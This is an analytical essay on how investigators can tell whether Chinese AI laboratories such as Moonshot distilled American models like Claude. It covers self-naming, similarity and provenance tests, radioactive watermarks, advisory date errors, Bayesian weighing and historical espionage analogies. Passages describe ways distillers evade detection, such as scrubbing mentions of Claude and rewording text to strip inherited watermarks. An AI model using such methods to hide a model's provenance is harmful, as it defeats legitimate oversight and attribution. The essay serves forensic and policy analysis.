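A screenshot of K3 identifying itself as Claude shows only that this happened once, perhaps after a leading question. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore statistically analysed K3's answers. The Insider reported that he found K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them, but gave no percentage. Thezvi, who also looked into the question, wrote that K3 did this sometimes but not usually.

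The Insider reported Greenblatt's result in an article about the copying of Fable 5. But according to Colville, Greenblatt concluded that Moonshot had trained K3 on data from an older Claude model, not from frontier models such as Fable 5. If Colville is right, the analysis supports Anthropic's February statement and counts against Kratsios's July statement. An official who knew only that "a researcher found signs of Claude in K3" could easily have thought it supported both.

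Self-naming also doesn't show how Claude's words reached the model. Moonshot may have collected them through fraudulent accounts, bought them, or picked them up from web pages where people had posted their conversations. American models reportedly make similar mistakes. A post on X, recorded by Backlist, a site that ranks such posts, claimed that Fable 5 was "likely distilled" from a French model because it introduced itself as that model in French. The post may well be a joke. It also claimed that Claude had earlier introduced itself as DeepSeek in Chinese, which few people in Washington would take as proof that Anthropic had copied DeepSeek.

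If a model never calls itself Claude, that also proves little, because a careful distiller can delete every mention of Claude from the data before training. The test therefore works best for catching careless laboratories.

Moonshot made the question easier to study when it published K3's parameters in late July. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), and few people have the hardware to run the model. Those who do can remove any hidden instruction about what the model should call itself and read the exact probability it assigns to the word "Claude". They cannot compare its parameters with Claude's, which are private, but such a comparison would probably settle little because distillation does not copy parameters.

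### Similar answers

A tester can also compare what two models write. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored how closely each model's answers resembled those of other models, at several levels of detail. They also looked for contradictions in how each model described its own identity. Most of the well-known models they tested showed a high degree of distillation, whether or not their developers had published the parameters. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and Doubao, made by the Chinese company ByteDance.

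The test is hard to use as evidence against one company, because most of the industry's models also score high. One of the few low scores went to a Chinese model. Strictly speaking, the test measures resemblance between models, though the researchers call it distillation. Two models can resemble each other because both learned from web pages full of ChatGPT's answers, or because their developers bought data from the same suppliers. In a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

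Lee and colleagues found more signs of distillation in base models than in finished assistants. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant. Some of its resemblance to other models may come from the enormous amounts of web text in its training data, though developers can also add another model's outputs at this stage.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a related test for whether someone made one model by adapting another. The test compares the suspect's outputs with those of the possible parent and of unrelated models, and flags the suspect if it agrees with the parent much more often than chance would explain. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs that the test flagged really were parent and child, and it caught 80% to 90% of such pairs.

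Those figures do not carry over to K3. The largest models in the trials had 4 billion parameters, and K3 has about 700 times as many. More importantly, the test detects whether a model began with another model's parameters, but a laboratory that distils Claude starts with its own model's parameters. An investigator would need error rates for distillation, measured on models whose training history is known, including some that learned about Claude only from the open web.

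### Watermarks

When Scott Bessent said in July that the US was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, he may have meant loose resemblances of this kind. Computer scientists use the word for something more exact, which is much stronger evidence.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a scheme in which a secret key divides the possible next fragments of text into a favoured and an unfavoured group at every step. The developer makes the model slightly more likely to choose a favoured fragment. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured fragments. If the groups are equal in size, ordinary text of 200 fragments should contain about 100 favoured ones. A count of 130 or more would come up by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

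A model trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the watermark's preference for certain words. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) reports detecting this preference when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with a less than one in 100,000 probability of such a result arising by chance. A result that strong required access to the suspect model's parameters, which Moonshot has provided for K3. The preference is determined by a secret key, so two laboratories would not arrive at it independently, as they might with a wrong name or a familiar style.

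An investigator still cannot tell from the watermark whether the text came from a fraudulent account or a dataset on Hugging Face. Distillers can also remove the watermark. Pan and colleagues found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) that targeted rewording of the training text eliminated the inherited watermark, as did correcting the student model's word choices while it was running. If a laboratory expected the test, a negative result is therefore weak evidence that it did not train on a rival's outputs.

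In the September advisory, the agencies suggested that companies quietly give suspected distillers altered answers, for example with a different style or a different but correct line of reasoning. This was meant to make the answers less useful, but it could also help show whether answers recorded in a company's logs were used for training. If a company gave a distinctive variation to only one group of accounts, and the same variation later appeared in a Chinese model, the company would have good evidence that the model was trained on those accounts' answers.

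### The fifteen-day objection

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to the American charge by comparing release dates. In an X post that Shen quoted, he wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days. The post was not a company statement. Other reports date K3's launch to 16 July, probably because of the time difference between China and the US.

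Xian's interval may be too short. Backlist's *Notably, the budget panel was comparable with Claude Fable 5 in performance* (2026) lists an X post from 13 June that compares other models with Fable 5. Vector Engineering Lab's website mentioned "Fable drama" by 18 June, and NDTV also put the release in June. Some people outside Anthropic therefore seem to have had access to Fable at least a month before K3 came out, though none of this shows that Moonshot was among them.

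A month would still be far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, because the first stage alone, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text, ordinarily takes months. A developer can add distilled answers much later, though, when it trains the nearly finished model on examples of good work. A laboratory with its accounts, software and questions ready could collect a batch of Fable's answers and use them in the last weeks of training. Xian refuted the idea that Moonshot had built all of K3 after Fable came out, but Kratsios had said only that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3.

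Paganini seems to have confused Moonshot with MiniMax in reporting that, according to the agencies, Moonshot redirected its requests to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours. SecureWorld attributed the same episode to MiniMax, and in February Anthropic had given a similar account of MiniMax. An analyst who relied on Paganini's article would have overestimated the evidence against Moonshot, because the short interval would be much less of an obstacle if Moonshot could start collecting that quickly.

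If Moonshot copied older Claude models, the timing problem disappears. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of collecting 3.4 million exchanges about five months before K3's release, which left plenty of time to use them. This explanation also fits Colville's version of Greenblatt's analysis. The general charge against Moonshot could then still hold, but the new claim in Kratsios's post, that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's latest model, would not.

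Days after K3's release, Thezvi wrote that distillation from Claude, probably much of it from Fable, was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Thezvi also passed on the hypothesis that, because Fable refuses many hacking tasks, a model that learned from it might be good at programming but oddly weak at hacking. K3 roughly fit that pattern, but it would also have done so if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking.

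Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, doubted that copying alone could explain K3. By Colville's summary, he argued that Moonshot would have had to do a lot of its own work to build such a model, even with distilled data. Lambert's point is consistent with Greenblatt's, and both could be right even if Moonshot had used Claude's answers.

The September advisory then repeated the specific charge. The agencies listed 18 American models, including Fable 5, that Moonshot had allegedly distilled for its K2 and K3 models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They dated the campaign to at least mid-2025, so Fable could have contributed a little at a late stage, after older models had contributed more. The public evidence makes it very likely that K3 learned from Claude's outputs in some form. The evidence that those outputs included Fable's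 is much weaker and, for now, rests mostly on the US government's word.

### The advisory's dates

The same advisory's account of DeepSeek includes other models, besides GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose dates do not fit. CyberScoop counted 12 American models that the company had allegedly used to develop R1 and V3. At least eight of them did not exist by January 2025, when DeepSeek had released both the original V3 (in December 2024) and the original R1 (that month).

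Both models had later versions. NIST tested R1-0528, named for its release date of 28 May 2025. Envisioning's *AI Model Orchestration*, a list of models by release month, dates DeepSeek V3.2 to December 2025. The agencies may have meant these versions too. The table shows which of the eight American models came out early enough to have contributed to each.

| American model | Released | Original R1, January 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |
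|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Possible | Possible |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Possible | Possible |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | No | Barely | Possible |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No | Possible |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No | Possible |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No | Possible |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No | Possible |

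The later versions resolve only part of the problem. Every model on the list could have contributed to V3.2, but only if the campaign continued well past mid-2025. According to Paganini, the agencies said it had ended by then. SecureWorld's summary says only that it had been running since late 2024, so the end date may be wrong. No known version of R1 came out late enough to have used the last four models in the table. Perhaps the agencies combined a list of every model DeepSeek had queried with a list of its best-known products, without checking whether each pairing was possible.

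The agencies do not appear to have issued a correction. SecureWorld and CyberScoop both repeated the list alongside R1 without remarking on the dates.

DeepSeek may still have distilled American models. The queries could all have happened as the agencies described, and some of the GPT-4 variants on the list were available in 2024. But of the listed models, only those variants could have helped with the original R1. The dates also weaken the agencies' objection to DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. That figure covered the original V3, so any distilled data it left out must have come from the GPT-4 variants or from models the agencies did not list.

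The entry for Moonshot's Kimi K2 is less clearly wrong. The agencies say GPT-4o contributed to K2, and GPT-4o came out in 2024. But K2 was first released in July 2025, almost as soon as the campaign that supposedly contributed to it had begun. The stated date of "at least mid-2025" allows for an earlier start, and the campaign could also have contributed to later versions of K2.

Such errors can spread, because later reports draw on earlier ones. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and a partner committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models. The committees had used the September advisory and consulted American AI developers, whose logs are presumably also behind many of the agencies' claims. An official who counted Anthropic, the agencies and Congress as three independent sources would therefore be overconfident.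 The committees also received classified briefings, which may have contained other evidence, such as intercepted messages, but outsiders cannot assess it.

### Weighing a single signal

The strength of a signal as evidence of copying depends on how much more common it is among copiers than among everyone else. Even a signal found in most copiers is weak evidence if it is almost as common among everyone else.

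Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory copied a model directly, by sending it questions and training on the answers. The official then learns that the laboratory's model sometimes calls itself by the other model's name. Suppose also that this happens in 90% of cases of direct copying, and in 45% of other cases, where the name came from web pages or purchased data. All of these numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

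P(copied | signal) = (0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50) ≈ 0.67.

The official should now be 67% confident that the laboratory copied the model, not 90%. The signal is twice as likely if the laboratory copied the model than if it did not, so it turns even odds into two to one. If only 5% of innocent laboratories' models used the wrong name, rather than 45%, the same signal would raise the probability to about 95%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on this rate, which nobody has measured for K3 or any similar model. The results of Lee and colleagues are a reason to suspect that it is not small.

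The conclusion also depends on what an official believed beforehand. An official who began at 20% would reach only 33%, while one who began at 80%, perhaps because of Anthropic's accusations in February, would reach 89%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same screenshot but would still disagree about what to do.

A second signal of the same strength would raise the first official's estimate from 67% to 80%, but only if it were independent of the first signal. If K3's name for itself and its Claude-like style both came from the same web pages, the style would add very little evidence beyond the name.

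The calculation also depends on whether "copied" means copying Fable or copying any Claude model. If every Claude model gives its name as Claude, K3's use of the name makes it more likely that Moonshot used Claude, but doesn't help an investigator tell whether it used Fable or an older model. For that, the investigator would need something that only Fable produces.

### Chips and courtrooms

Physical evidence can come much closer to certainty. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor that China had presented as an alternative to Nvidia's, and found inside it a chip made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. US export controls had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. A chip's structure under a microscope shows how it was made, and a Chinese factory would be very unlikely to produce TSMC's structure by accident, so the 45%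 in the example above falls to nearly zero.

The teardown showed where that component came from, but not how Huawei got it. TSMC and others used business records to trace the route. TSMC found that the chip matched one it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The teardown could not show whether anyone at TSMC had known the real customer, or how many more of the chips Huawei had.

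Inspection would be less decisive for the claim that Moonshot used servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. Serial numbers could prove that the company had the servers, and perhaps who first bought them, but an investigator would need the company's own computing records to prove that K3, rather than some other model, was trained on them.

A criminal trial can make such internal records public and let the defence challenge them, but few distillation disputes are likely to reach trial as theft cases. Commentators have pointed out that American copyright law does not protect a model's outputs, and Colville cites the investor Kevin Xu's view that distillation does not legally count as theft of intellectual property in the US. Even perfect proof of distillation might therefore not prove the "heist" of intellectual property that the State Department official Jacob Helberg alleged in July,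 though fraudulent accounts and broken contracts could support other legal claims.

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024, took files describing the chips and software of Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors said that Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Ding was working at the time with two Chinese technology companies, one of which Ding had founded. Investigators have to infer much less from a log of a named employee's uploads and the files themselves than from millions of requests made through a reseller.

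In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of both stealing trade secrets and economic espionage. The two offences differ mainly in the intention that prosecutors must prove. For theft, they had to show that Ding meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew that this would harm the company. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, or knew that it would. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, in which Ding wrote of helping China match international standards in computing infrastructure.

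The judge later upheld the theft verdicts but rejected the economic espionage verdicts, and the case went to appeal. The judge and the jury had seen the same files and upload records but disagreed about whether the evidence connected the theft to the Chinese state. Neither had to decide whether any Chinese company had built anything with what Ding took, because stealing a trade secret is a crime even if nobody uses it.

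## How much of a rival's gain does copying or espionage explain?

A government trying to predict a rival's next model has to know how much copying helped, not just whether it happened. Even proof that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers would not show how much worse K3 would have been without them, or how much later it would have been released.

Copying's contribution is the difference between how far a developer trails now and how far it would have trailed without copying. Suppose a developer is six months behind the best American model and would have been nine months behind if it had never copied anything. Copying then contributed three months. The developer's own research, chips and staff, and what it learned from published work, explain why it would have been only nine months behind and not several years. If American companies block the copying, the developer's lag should grow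 to nine months and then stay there, but an official who credits the whole model to copying will expect the developer to stall.

Contributions measured this way do not necessarily sum to their combined effect. Suppose the same developer would trail by ten months without its smuggled chips, which makes their contribution four months, compared with three for copying. Losing both could set the developer back by more or less than seven months. If the copied answers had been making up for a shortage of chips, the setback might be nine months, because neither could compensate for the loss of the other. If the answers were of little use without the chips needed to train on them, the setback might be only five months.

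How much copying explains also depends on what the developer would have done instead. It might fall to nine months behind when the copying stops, then recover to seven by paying experts to write examples like those it used to copy. Copying may also contribute more to a country's progress than to one company's, since other developers can learn from the copier's published models.

### The argument from scale

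NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development, but reported no measured effect on any model. They based this claim on the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns, some of which were certainly large. Z.AI had collected billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and refine its own software. Even a perfect measurement of distillation would miss this help, because it doesn't pass through training data.

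The Center for a New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026) makes a fuller case for the importance of copying. It describes training as cumulative. A better starting model can solve harder practice problems, so it learns more from them and can then produce better data for the next model. Copied answers therefore continue to help a developer after the step where it uses them.

CNAS also compares the amount copied with the amount a developer needs. Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February held 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the worked examples DeepSeek used to train R1 held 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that even if the copied tokens are divided among the three accused companies, the amount per company exceeds R1's examples by "orders of magnitude".

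Dividing the tokens equally would give each company about eight to 21 times as many as R1's examples contained, but the shares were far from equal. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumed, that is 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's examples contained. MiniMax, with 13 million exchanges, got at least 130 billion. Based on the traffic that Anthropic detected, the argument from volume is strong for MiniMax but weak for DeepSeek, whose success started the debate.

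CNAS adds that skilled companies in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to go to so much trouble for nothing. That is fair, but it shows only that they expected the answers to be worth more than they cost. Fraudulent accounts cost far less than a data centre, so a company might reasonably pay for them even to gain just a few weeks.

Some evidence also comes from inside China. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry. Much of this work is meant to give small, cheap models a few selected skills, so it is better evidence of how common distillation is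 than of how much distillation adds to a model like K3.

CNAS acknowledges that nobody has directly measured the gain from copying. Researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with answers copied from American models and once without. They lack the base model, the developer's private data, and the copied answers, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are a poor substitute. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which would be expected if they had learned from American models' answers. But a company with limited resources would produce the same pattern by concentrating on the skills customers pay for.

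### Which stages of training benefit

Lambert argued in Interconnects in February that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model, though he thought the quantities taken by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve theirs. His more detailed article in August, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that copied answers help mainly during supervised fine-tuning, the middle part of training, when the developer shows a model worked solutions to imitate.

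| Stage | What happens | What another company's model can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict text from an enormous collection | Extra text, and help removing errors and duplicates |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates good solutions | The solutions themselves, ideally with the reasoning behind them |
| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes | Grades for the attempts, but not the attempts |

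Copied solutions are most useful to a developer that has little to start from in a field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics test on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese developer could first train its model on an American model's answers to a set of physics problems. It would then have to produce and filter many more examples and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of a model's final ability. Lambert therefore thinks distillation, or training on another model's answers, is becoming less important.

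CNAS and Lambert disagree most about grading. A developer can automatically check a model's answer to a simple sum. But CNAS argues that only a very capable model can judge whether a large program has been converted into another language without breaking anything, and that access to an American model is therefore valuable. Lambert replies that such grades are messy and that a developer could not afford to use Fable 5 for them at the scale needed. DeepSeek did have Claude grade answers, but Lambert thinks it did so too rarely for anything more than a small experiment or an early version of its own grader.

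The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert reports that the teams behind leading open collections of reasoning examples have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. Losing access to the newest American models may therefore matter less than their scores suggest.

Beren Millidge argued in June that copied answers are useful but not essential. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other companies' models. Copied answers help a model start to succeed at a task, which it must do at least occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it. A developer can also get a model to that point by having it attempt each problem many times and training it on the best attempts, though this takes more computing power. Millidge points out that DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a version trained by reinforcement learning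 alone, with no reasoning examples to imitate. It worked, though it was less efficient and somewhat odd. This shows that a developer can teach a model to reason without copying anyone's reasoning, but the version may still have owed something to American models, because its base model may have learned from their answers on the open web.

### Could developers replace the copied answers?

American laboratories pay companies such as Scale AI and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has no comparable industry. CNAS takes this to suggest that Chinese developers depend on American models for such material. Millidge argues instead that China has plenty of experts who could do the work, and that laboratories copy from models because it is much cheaper than organising people.

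Kevin Xu, an investor, visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories before writing about the question on his blog, Interconnected. One team told him it had tried Chinese data suppliers and found their work too poor to use. Xu still expects a data industry to develop if developers need one, because the business is easy to enter. He predicts that a complete end to distillation would temporarily set back some laboratories.

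CNAS could be right about the first year after a cut-off and Xu about later years. In the earlier example, the lag would jump from six months to nine, then shrink as the developer found other data. A forecast based on the first few months would be too pessimistic about the developer.

Xu also argues that independent laboratories such as Moonshot need copied data more than those inside large technology groups, which can use data from the rest of the business. But the September advisory accused Alibaba, one of those groups, of distilling Claude and GPT-5. Anthropic has since reported almost 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, possibly by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* ("US restrictions and OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences have slowed AI model development in China").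 That is about 12 times the February total. Large groups may need answers from American models more than Xu thought, or they may take them just because they are cheap.

Xu and Lambert both disagree with Scott Bessent's claim that companies that distil can never get ahead. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that to how well Anthropic distilled Sonnet from versions of Opus. Xu notes that people build the models, and that a good engineer can improve on what the teacher model supplied.

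### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how laboratories that spend so much less stay close to the leaders. They can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each route narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one.

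Epoch AI doubts that the first two have a large enough effect. Inventing methods takes experiments, which use most of a laboratory's computing power, and the richest companies can also pay the most for researchers. Reproducing other people's methods can be quick, though American companies can also learn from Chinese papers. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

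Distillation is more lopsided, and the best-known measurements of it come from smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family that were trained on R1's answers. The table gives their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition math problems, and on the science test GPQA Diamond. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
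|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distilling R1 can take as few as 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that models distilled this way needed several times less pre-training computing power to reach their GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times less to reach their MATH scores. These savings differ too much for either test to be a reliable measure alone. Across a wider set of tests, Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods used, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses that distillation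 reduces the computing power a laboratory needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten.

Conditions in the Qwen experiment also favored distillation more than those in the dispute over Claude. The students had access to R1's full reasoning, while distillers have to use tricks to extract the reasoning of American models. Unlike K3, the students also started far behind their teacher.

Converting a reduction in computing power into months requires an assumption about how quickly the power needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a method that cuts it by a factor of s brings that ability within reach ln(s)/ln(r) years sooner. If r is 4, for illustration, the three months in the earlier example require s to be about 1.4, a reduction of roughly 30%. A method that cut the power needed by a factor of three would bring the ability within reach nine and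 a half months sooner, so a developer that trailed by six months with its help would have trailed by more than 15 without it.

Epoch AI's "several-fold" figure probably does not hold for the whole of a model's development. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, and copied answers do not remove the need for those experiments. If the figure did hold throughout, copying would explain more of the Chinese position than Lambert allows.

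### The delays of late 2026

American companies strengthened their defences against distillation during 2026, and on 19 November a US rule began restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. If Chinese developers depended heavily on distillation or on those chips, their progress should now slow.

Reuters reported signs of a slowdown a week later (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Two people familiar with Z.AI's plans said the company had meant to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more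 if it lost all overseas computing power. In that case, GSMinfo wrote, Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

A July 2027 release date for K4 is weak evidence of a delay. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would come a year after K3, just as K3 came a year after K2. K4 would be late only if Moonshot had planned to go straight from K3 to K4 in six months.

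GLM-5.5 missed its planned date, but the chip rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported this. Some data centre operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to keep serving Chinese customers, according to the US broadcaster VOA. The safeguards are therefore a more likely cause of the November delay than the rule. But Z.AI was attempting a model four times the size of the one underlying its latest release, and projects like that run late for many reasons. Semafor reported in *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) that DeepSeek had postponed a model that year after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

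Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to VOA that safeguards should soon slow updates to existing models, which depend on the later stages of training, while the chip rule should slow new flagships, which need enormous pre-training runs. Z.AI's first results do not fit this prediction well. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, an update to an existing model, while safeguards had reportedly delayed its flagship. Z.AI may have trained GLM-5.4 on answers it had already collected, which the safeguards could not affect.

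Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and it also began learning from Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to query. If K4 disappoints, outsiders won't know how much to blame on fewer chips and how much on different teacher models. Moonshot denies that K3's improvement came from distillation and credits the model's design.

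Comparing companies could help show how much of a rival's gain comes from copying or espionage. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei.

| Result in 2027 | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Moonshot and Alibaba slip, while Z.AI and DeepSeek keep pace | Overseas chips mattered most |
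| Moonshot and Z.AI slip, while Alibaba keeps pace | Copying mattered most, and more to independent laboratories |
| All four keep pace | Both mattered little, or the companies found substitutes or evaded the restrictions |
| All four slip | Either cause or both, or faster American progress |

For this comparison, analysts would need scores on tests they had chosen in advance as well as release dates, because a company can keep to its schedule by releasing a weaker model. Ideally, some tests would cover fields that were new to the Chinese developers, where Lambert expects copied answers to help most. Analysts would also need to allow for trends that began before the chip rule. Months before the rule, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might already be widening.

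### East German spies and stealth fighters

Nobody has measured copying between AI developers as thoroughly as Glitz and Meyersson (2020) measured East German industrial espionage in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. The Stasi, East Germany's security service, recorded the date, source and subject of each piece of technical information its informants in the West supplied, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson used it to estimate what the spying achieved between 1970 and 1989. They matched 151,627 items to 16 branches of industry, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

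They compared the items with each industry's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. This tested whether industries that received more stolen information then gained on their West German counterparts faster than other industries did. They accounted for patent applications on both sides and for how far behind each East German industry had started.

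The Stasi may have sent its spies after industries that were going to improve anyway. The 2017 version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson) addresses this problem in two ways. One counts only information from informants who had been active since the start of the period, before anyone could know which industries would do well. The other uses cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the basic comparison. The paper also checked that the stolen information did not appear to "explain" changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which had not received it.

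"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" (2020) estimates that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. This means that spying raised it by about 15%. The benefit came to roughly 10 billion euros a year, but East Germany remained far behind. About two-thirds of the items its spies supplied concerned computers and electronics. The paper's 2017 version put the productivity gap in that sector at 416% in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 562% without spying.

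Relatively few high-quality items produced most of the benefit East Germany got from spying on West Germany, so the number of copied tokens may be a poor measure of what a rival gains from distillation. Espionage helped most in industries that were already close to West German standards, and the leading Chinese laboratories are similarly close to American ones. It also displaced some of East Germany's own research. If distillation does the same in China, blocking it could eventually push Chinese developers to build the data industry they lack.

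The size of the East German effect is harder to apply to China. A Western embargo left East Germany with few legal ways to get the same knowledge, while Chinese laboratories can read American papers and download American open-weight models, so they would have more to rely on without copying. They also copy much faster than East Germany did. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip on behalf of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, and the first relevant material in the Stasi's records arrived 18 months later. The Chinese laboratory MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within a day.

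Even a complete set of stolen plans may not be enough to build a working weapon. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) compares Germany's imitation of British battleships before the First World War with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. Germany built a ship comparable to HMS Dreadnought, but China has struggled with the aircraft. The paper's explanation is that weapons have become enormously more complex, which has changed how countries produce them, so imitation no longer saves much time or money.

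Distillation resembles the fighter in that the copier gets the answers without the training system that produced them, and has to build its own. Lambert's view that distillation matters less as training grows more complicated is close to Gilli and Gilli's argument. But an AI developer can test copied answers on a small model fairly quickly and discard them if they do not help, while an aircraft maker may wait years to learn that an engine falls short.

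The argument fails for stolen parameters. A thief with Claude's parameter file, enough chips and suitable software could run the model without understanding or rebuilding any part of Anthropic's training process.

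## Why might a government misjudge the source of a rival's success?

Specialists in Chinese AI disagree about how much of it comes from copying, and most of the evidence that could settle the question is private. Officials who need an answer right away have to rely on something else, usually their existing opinion of China.

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) sets out 14 tendencies in how governments read one another. The most basic is that decision-makers fit new information into theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in the theory. Jervis cites an experiment in which people looked briefly at playing cards, some with the suits and colours reversed. They took longer to recognise the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once a person's guess had been partly confirmed, almost nothing could change it.

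Jervis's historical example is the German attack on Norway. The British and Norwegians had detected German ships moving towards Norway but expected them to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course fitted either plan, and both governments took it as proof of the one they expected. Jervis thought they should have been less sure of their guess, though he didn't think it was foolish. The small training budget that DeepSeek reported for V3 was similarly ambiguous. An official who expected Chinese ingenuity and one who expected theft could each have taken it as confirmation.

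### A rival that looks more organised than it is

Governments also tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. According to Jervis, this is partly because officials know about the quarrels and ignored instructions in their own government but see only what the rival's government ends up doing. In the late 1880s, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's conduct was official policy.

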